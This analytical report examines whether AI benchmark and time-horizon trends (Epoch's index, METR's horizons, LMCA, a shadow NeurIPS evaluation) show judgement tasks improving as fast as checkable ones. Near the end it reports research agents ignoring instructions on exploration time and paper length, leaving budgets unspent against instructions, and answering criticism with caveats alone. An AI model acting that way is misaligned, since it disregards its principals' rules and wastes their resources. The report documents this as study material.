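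Released models also trail what developers have already built. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the November model well above Fable 5.2.

### Tests for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It judged each kind by how well it predicted later data, fitting the curve to the early models, predicting the next six months, then adding a data point and repeating.

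Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described progress on the first three measures. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and most have had a lot of reinforcement learning. They started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the test established that progress sped up but not how fast it will be.

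Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have focused their training and answers are easy to check. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

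WeirdML can't settle that question, because its answers are checkable too. If the lack of acceleration is real, it shows that gains from the new training can fail to carry over even to a programming task when the conditions are unfamiliar. That is a reason to doubt that they carry over fully to judgement tasks, but WeirdML doesn't measure judgement.

A second acceleration may have followed. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't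 fully check the estimate.

The evidence for faster progress rests largely on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

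The choice of models matters a good deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a class of larger models, with the same pace of progress before and after. The internal models don't fit that pattern. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways. In one version, which included both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new pace was 1.63 times the old one. Some acceleration appears under most of these choices, but "twice" the old pace is a rough figure.

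METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes, proposed a simpler cause. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have given Anthropic the same gain it gave OpenAI a year earlier. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled, and did so only once.

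If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the break, judgement tasks may have benefited little. If faster research caused it, the speedup could help with anything researchers choose to work on, including judgement, though they would still need a way to tell whether they were succeeding. METR cautioned that the index may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work.

### Why a curve against dates isn't a curve against compute

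Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he says public estimates have usually been too high.

If a developer used 10^25 operations to train its largest model in 2023 and kept to the industry's growth rate of about five times a year, it would be using more than 10^27 by 2026. A forecaster who assumed that figure for a model trained on 10^26 would attribute too much of the model's improvement to compute, and would then expect too sharp a slowdown if compute stopped growing. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more.

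Scores can also rise with almost no change in pretraining loss, at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. In Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises in Japanese, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The 7-point rise from 3.6 to 3.7 alone equals half a year of progress at the ECI's usual pace.

It is hard to say what share of progress is due to algorithms, because some of them help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The fourfold gain needs both the idea and the compute, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. If compute stopped growing, these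 gains would shrink too. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The source of the index gains matters more for judgement than their total. As later training accounts for more of the trend, there is less reason to assume that a 14-point gain improves judgement as much as it did when most gains came from pretraining.

### Whether one gain predicts the next

An older objection is that progress on any particular task is unpredictable even when average progress is smooth. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, an essay from 2022, compared each task's improvement from a small model to a medium one with its improvement from the medium model to a large one. The correlation was about zero for Gopher, a DeepMind model family. For Google's PaLM, the first gain explained only 4 percent of the variation in the second. Tasks that had improved quickly were no more likely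 than others to keep improving quickly.

Readers replied that the scores were noisy, since many tasks had only about 100 questions. The essay's author answered that noise should make the correlation negative, because when a medium model scores high on a task by luck, the first gain is larger and the second is smaller. Noise alone would have that effect, but real differences between tasks push the correlation up, and the two effects can cancel out.

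Suppose that tasks do differ in how fast they improve, with a standard deviation of 5 points per step, and that each score has independent noise of 5 points, roughly what chance produces on 100 questions. The expected correlation is then zero. With 400 questions per task, the noise halves and the correlation rises to 0.5. The author reasonably thought the effects were unlikely to cancel so neatly in one dataset after another.

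S-shaped curves are another reason, because a large gain can come just before a small one even when the curve is perfectly regular. Several readers suggested converting percentages to log-odds. The Gopher correlation stayed at zero after this conversion, although one reader found a positive correlation in the PaLM data.

The essay makes a good case against forecasting performance on a task from its most recent gain. That argument doesn't apply to Ruan and colleagues' approach, which uses dozens of models and takes most of its information from other tasks.

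### No scale has equal units

The other objection is to the vertical axis, because the same scores can show progress slowing, holding steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. For example, four generations of models might score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent on a benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 23, 15 and 7, so progress is slowing. On the ECI's formula, with a slope of 1, each step is one unit, so progress is steady. The odds of success are 1 to 1, then about 3 to 1, 7 to 1 and 20 to 1, so on that scale progress is accelerating.

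Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are equal only under the formula Epoch AI assumed. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and hardly change the order of the models, but space them differently. A straight line on the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither is the true shape of progress.

The mix of benchmarks can also change the slope of the trend. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models to do those things. An index that gives more and more weight to what the newest models do best can turn upwards without any general acceleration. dprkay suggests the opposite bias is also possible, because researchers write harder tests when models improve, which could keep the index close to a straight line however fast models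 are improving.

These choices can affect whether a safety threshold counts as crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as before, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if a point near 170 represents as much capability as a point near 140.

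Ruan and colleagues measure each model's capability by the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On the first component alone, a Falcon model trained with 10^24 operations scores 0.43, which a Llama 2 model would reach with about 4 × 10^23. This scale has a consistent unit, because an operation is the same size everywhere on it. But the conversion is reliable only in the range that the Llama 2 models cover, and today's best models are far outside it. It also measures how much compute an improvement takes, which may be a poor guide to the improvement's value.

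A plateau across several model generations is a real finding on any scale, provided the test still has room for better scores, because rescaling can't make a flat series rise. A difference between the rates of progress on checkable and judgement tasks is harder to establish because the two are measured on different scales, but dates can help. Suppose AI matches a typical professional on checkable tasks in 2024 and on judgement tasks in 2026, then matches the best tenth of professionals on checkable tasks in 2025 and on judgement tasks in 2029. The delay has grown from two years to four, whichever scales are used. This comparison requires people to take the same tests as the models, but most benchmarks in these indices rank models only against each other.

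### How much judgement the benchmarks contain

Automatically scored benchmarks need a clear goal and a quick check, so the only feature of contextual judgement they can easily include is that relevant facts lie outside the instructions. For example, a test for agents may put a necessary detail in a file that the model has to open without being told to.

Contextual judgement could still track the common factor in benchmark scores. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component explained most of the variation across subjects as different as common sense and arithmetic, and the components also predicted performance on agent tasks that were not used to construct them. If decisions about unclear goals draw on the same general ability, the first component would track those too. But the analysis can only find factors that are present in the tests. The only truthfulness benchmark had a weight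 of 0.08 in the first component, against 0.55 for school mathematics, so a model could become much more truthful with little change in its score on that component.

The correlations also come mostly from models whose abilities grew together during pretraining. Since then, mathematical ability has improved more than ability in other subjects at the same compute, so a factor that linked judgement to mathematics in 2023 may not do so in 2026.

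Researchers could test this directly by giving 15 existing models the same 50 judgement tasks, having two experts grade every answer, and estimating β. At an hour per grading, that is 1,500 hours of expert time, a little less than one person's working year. The sample would have to include models from before and after reasoning models arrived, and the graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

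## Tasks timed against people: the time-horizon trend

A time horizon compares models with people on the same tasks. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates is now one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Nearly all the tasks are programming and research-engineering problems that a computer can score. But METR also tested whether the trend holds on messier tasks, and those tests come closer to measuring contextual judgement than most benchmarks do.

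### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program that does it, takes 56 minutes. The longest task takes 30 hours.

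To get these figures, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve for each model:

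p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length t rather than a value estimated from the models' scores. The probability of success is p, and the 50 percent time horizon is h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. By the formula, it has an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. The model would reach 98 percent only on tasks of about 80 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high reliability because it would need far more tasks to measure them.

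The two hours measure a task's difficulty, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decides most of these cases.

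Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings. The line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time for the 80 percent horizon is almost the same, at 204 days.

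Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend's slope than in any single point on it. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope.

### From seven months to under four

The doubling time has shortened since then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts it at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

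METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes a revised suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or estimated length of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old version to 131 on the new one. Changing the tasks and testing software therefore shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points. It describes time horizons as now growing about tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

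By then the best models were almost too capable for the suite to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to separate one strong model from another, and researchers had often guessed the lengths of those tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

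METR published a replacement in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range from about fivefold to fiftyfold. The interval excludes METR's original estimate of seven months, but January's estimate of 131 days (about 4.3 months) is well within it. The new figure therefore confirms that progress is faster than METR first measured, but doesn't show that it sped up again during 2026.

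According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended ones. Few of its tasks have been timed with people, so the time horizons plotted for the newest models depend heavily on estimates of how long a person would need.

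### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

Estimates of individual models' horizons are less reliable than the neat chart suggests. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real model had failed some very easy tasks, and the fitted curve had to slope gently to account for those failures, which also raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

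Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 12-hour estimate by up to 35 percent. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered it by 40 percent, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

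The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, so the noise probably inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

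Uncertainty in the human times has little effect on the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

Errors that grow with task length can distort the slope. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

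Overestimating how long people take on the long tasks would have the opposite effect. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a list of the method's limitations written nine months after the paper, argues that even this kind of error would barely change the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But Kwa also reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging the 2025 acceleration, because most of the longer tasks haven't been timed with people.

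Growth by a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or 12 if the longest tasks are really half as long as METR thinks. But at one doubling every 131 days, a single year contains only 2.8 doublings. If one of those comes from an error in task length, the true doubling time for that year is about 204 days, which matches the old trend. Over three years, the same error matters much less, raising the doubling time from 131 days to about 149. Another of METR's checks offers some reassurance, since capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

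*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines a different assumption, that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and plotted difficulty against the time people need. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a modest improvement can move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the next tenfold step, to five hours, takes much more. Outside the flat region, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of length, and they don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons. But they see no reason in advance to expect the pattern to continue for longer tasks, which the newest models' horizons depend on.

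*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to using a fixed success rate when people also fail long tasks. In the original paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51 percent) on the longer suites, so a model that passes half the time may be doing about as well as the professionals. METR replies that its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks, and Kwa adds that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the work. According to ErnestScribbler, taking the failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. That would shift the trend line up by roughly half a doubling, but it wouldn't help much in telling whether judgement is improving at the same rate.

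### Messier tasks and missing context

The most useful of METR's checks for that question is a list of 16 "messiness" factors, which are features common in practical work but rare in benchmarks. A task counts as messier if, for example, it is novel, limits the resources available or takes place in an environment that changes as the agent works. Kwa and colleagues scored their roughly 100 longer tasks on all 16 factors.

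At any given length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But when the researchers split the tasks into a less messy group and a messier one, they found no sign of a plateau in the messier group, and performance improved at a similar pace in both, as expected with a level gap.

The test is weaker evidence about judgement than it first appears, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically and so were quick to check. It also ends with models from early 2025. The doubling time has roughly halved since then, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a likely cause, so progress could have sped up on tidy tasks while continuing at its old rate on messier ones. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.

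The researchers also read through 63 failed attempts, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up or stopped too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts don't show that o1 was worse than GPT-4 at knowing when a job was finished. But they fit the paper's broader observation that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for relevant information.

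In another experiment, METR tested the effect of knowing facts that aren't in the instructions. It gave outside contractors and AI agents a small set of changes to make to its software, all of which its own staff had already made as pull requests. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were about what one would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times.

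So an agent resembled a competent newcomer to the project. If an agent has a two-hour horizon measured against contractors, a maintainer would take between 7 and 24 minutes to do the same tasks. METR accepts this reading of its chart and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Part of the maintainers' advantage is judgement that draws on knowing what colleagues want and what they have already tried, though part is just knowing where a file is. The experiment measured the gap in a small sample at one point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

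The measured growth rate can also depend on whose speed is used to set task lengths. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from large public projects, using estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. On these tasks the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The researchers think much of the difference arises because the estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks, which made weak models look weaker than they were and later progress look faster. This problem would be worse for judgement tasks, because people disagree about when such a task is done.

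Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because they have to be scored mechanically. Kwa largely agrees, and thinks the bias is hard to remove because companies train their models on gradable tasks. To avoid overstating how well models perform in practice, METR would have to invent settings more realistic than the ones those companies build for training. METR also tends to write tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work that models are about to master. No task in the old suite requires the agent to talk to a person along the way, but most projects that take several years involve other people, so Kwa finds it unclear what a horizon of that length would mean.

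METR's November update begins to address this with tasks whose results its own staff graded, on which models did poorly.

### Other kinds of work

Horizons in other fields differ widely. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor visual perception. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world. Horizons still followed similar exponential trends across the fields METR examined.

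Fields that lag software by a factor of 100 can still improve at a similar pace, which gives moderate support to extending the software trend to judgement. But difficulty reading a screen is a different problem from an unclear goal, because researchers can train a model to read a screen with the same automatic checks they use for code.

The time-horizon method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model, and in some fields they are not. METR found little relation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

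SWE-Lancer, the most puzzling case, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that clients had paid for, worth over a million dollars in total. OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Kwa had expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and doesn't know why it failed. Freelance prices also depend on urgency, how clearly the client described the job and what the client could afford, so the result may reflect how prices are set more than what models can do. It may also mean that the difficulty of practical jobs depends less on their length than METR's suite implies.

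The time horizon is almost meaningless when task length hardly predicts success. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, a model whose success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 50 to 55 percent gains about a quarter in horizon. If β were 0.1, the same five points would multiply the horizon by more than seven, so very modest progress could produce a very short doubling time. Judgement tasks may plausibly have this problem, since choosing between two suppliers can take ten minutes and still be harder to get right than a week of routine coding. A fair test would first have to show that human time, or some other measure of difficulty, predicts how well models do on judgement tasks.

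### From a gap to a delay

Where horizons are meaningful and two kinds of work improve at the same rate, a gap in level converts directly into a delay. Suppose horizons on both kinds double every d months, and the horizon on judgement tasks is shorter by a factor of r. After Δ months the judgement horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(Δ/d). It reaches the level that checkable tasks have today when that factor equals r, so:

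Δ = d × log₂ r

A tenfold gap is 3.32 doublings, which is a delay of 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The doubling time is uncertain, and METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months gives a delay of 7 to 16 months. The table applies the formula to the gaps METR measured, at both the November doubling time and the original one.

| Comparison | Gap in horizon | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
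|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent success instead of 50 | 4 to 6 times | 7 to 9 months | 14 to 18 months |
| Maintainers' time instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 times | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 times | 19 to 24 months | 37 to 47 months |

These delays are short. If AI lagged on judgement but improved at the same rate as on software tasks, even a hundredfold gap would close to today's software level in about two years at the current pace. The evidence for equal rates varies from row to row. It is strong for the 80 percent horizon, because the two doubling times differed by only three days in the original data. METR also found similar trends for visual computer use. Nobody has measured a trend for work that depends on a maintainer's knowledge.

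If the two horizons grow at different rates, the delay depends on the slower rate. With the same tenfold gap, if judgement horizons double every 7 months and checkable ones every 3.6, judgement horizons would take 23 months to reach today's checkable level. A year later, checkable horizons would have grown tenfold and judgement horizons 3.3-fold, so the gap would be about 31-fold and the delay would have grown to 35 months.

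Naam argues that the rates already differ inside OpenAI, where horizons on internal research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But the comparison covers only about four months, and one of the two sets of horizons was inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured on OpenAI's tasks.

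## Work that experts accept or reject

An expert can decide whether work is good enough to use even when no automatic test for it exists. Studies that use these decisions come closer to measuring contextual judgement than any benchmark scored by a program. Because they are slow and expensive, most are small and test only one generation of models, so they can reveal a gap but not whether it is growing.

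### Designing an evaluation for METR

METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time of horizons at 3.6 months, but it also included tasks on which models did much worse. According to the Russian news report *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026), METR added 36 harder tasks in 12 categories to 222 from its older suite. In one of the added tasks, an AI agent must design a new evaluation that would help METR study AI progress, and METR's researchers score the design.

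A good evaluation design depends on what METR's staff already know, which results would change their minds and what they could realistically run. Any set of instructions would leave out much of this. Nobody can check quickly whether a design is informative, because the only sure way is to build the evaluation and try it on several models.

Press accounts of the result seem to disagree. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, states that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes METR as placing Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Antipov, the researchers found no design informative enough to include in their report, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. The best designs had reached the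 borderline of METR's standard but did not add enough for METR to use any of them.

The models also tended to propose familiar kinds of test with automatically checkable answers, even when METR had asked for something else. This could result from reinforcement learning on such tests or from pretraining, since most published AI benchmarks are of that kind.

This study does span more than one generation of models, and the change over the year is evidence against a plateau. But it can't give a rate of improvement, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is undefined. "Clearly below" could describe a design that narrowly misses or one that is hopeless. The study therefore can't show whether the designs improved faster or slower than time horizons on checkable tasks.

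### Scoring philosophical arguments

METR's other judgement task has numerical results that cover a longer period. Models score the quality of critiques of philosophical arguments. The material appears to come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset built at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR (2026) also used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 before release.

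Each item in LMCA pairs a position with a critique meant to refute it. The position may be a single line or an essay of many pages, on topics such as decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version, lists seven criteria on which experts rated the critiques, including strength, correctness, clarity and an overall score. The idea is that experts can judge an argument more easily than they can settle the question it is about. For example, an expert doesn't need to know what people owe to future generations to see that a critique attacks a claim that isn't in the position.

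Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. The score is 1 if the two sets of ratings have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a model that overrated every critique by the same large amount could still score 1.

According to Antipov, the best models now exceed the estimated agreement of experts who had five minutes for each analysis, but no public model matches experts who had fifteen. Whether the usual summary, "fell short of human performance", is accurate therefore depends on how long the experts spent.

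Beating the agreement between two experts is also a lower standard than judging well. Suppose each expert's rating is the argument's true quality plus an independent random error, the errors are equally large, and two experts' ratings correlate at r. The ratings of a judge who always saw the true quality would then correlate with either expert's at the square root of r, or about 0.71 if r is 0.5. A model whose ratings correlated with an expert's at 0.6 would agree with that expert better than a second expert does, but would still fall well short of the perfect judge's 0.71.

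The dataset relies heavily on one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the arguments. According to Redwood's description on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, it contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings in all, so more than half of the arguments have only one rating. To a large extent, a model's score therefore measures how well it agrees with Cooper. Cooper may be an excellent judge, but a model could raise its score by learning Cooper's preferences, and a panel of other philosophers might not see the same improvement.

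LMCA covers many model generations. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that scores have risen steadily over three years and that, if the trend since 2023 continues, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. The steady rise is good evidence that performance on this task has not plateaued. The 2028 forecast is less secure, because it assumes that the score, which is a correlation, will keep rising at the same pace as it nears the limit set by noise in the experts' own ratings.

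Todd argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. That would be a level gap. But Todd also allows that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, which would be a rate gap. Measuring the delay at only one date can't show which kind of gap it is. At the current pace, a two-year delay amounts to about a hundredfold gap in time horizon.

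Scoring an argument is a narrow kind of judgement, because the model is given everything it needs to read and someone else has already decided which argument is worth making. Todd points to a second test by Redwood that is closer to ordinary work. In it, models comment on researchers' notes about AI alignment, and people grade the comments. It has produced similar results.

### Research graded by the people who had done it

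*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work where they also had to choose what to argue. The researchers found two papers that were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would any submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, because nobody has published it, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

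The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for experiments, its own machine and access to the open web. It did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tabular data | Main comments |
|---|---|---|---|
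| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Poorly justified data and experiments; conclusions the evidence didn't support |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense, with no sign of what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Little interest beyond earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Some new data and methods on borrowed foundations |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | Clear rejections |
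| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | |

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets, which they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and when an effect failed to appear they presented its absence as a finding, even though small datasets often fail to show real effects. The agents lacked the ability to tell when a negative result is meaningful, which is a large part of a researcher's judgement.

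The agents also used their resources badly, ending both runs with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left, although they could see their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest. In both runs, they dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no fundamental change to their approach after that. They ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so both papers would have broken the conference's technical requirements.

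The agents' handling of criticism is the result most relevant to interpreting LMCA. Their instructions told them to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So models could recognise weak research, but agents built on them couldn't use that ability to produce better research. A model's rising score for rating arguments may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will choose its next experiment.

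Two rejections alone are very weak evidence about an agent's ability. An agent that wrote acceptable papers 78 percent of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, two papers picked at random have a better than even chance of both being rejected. The study is useful evidence because of the low scores and the detailed account of what went wrong.

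Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such bias could lower a score for originality or significance, but it can't explain a paper that is over the length limit or a budget left unspent. The researchers also repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. Nearly all of the same failures appeared, so a defect in OpenClaw is unlikely to have caused them.

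Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) has since tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

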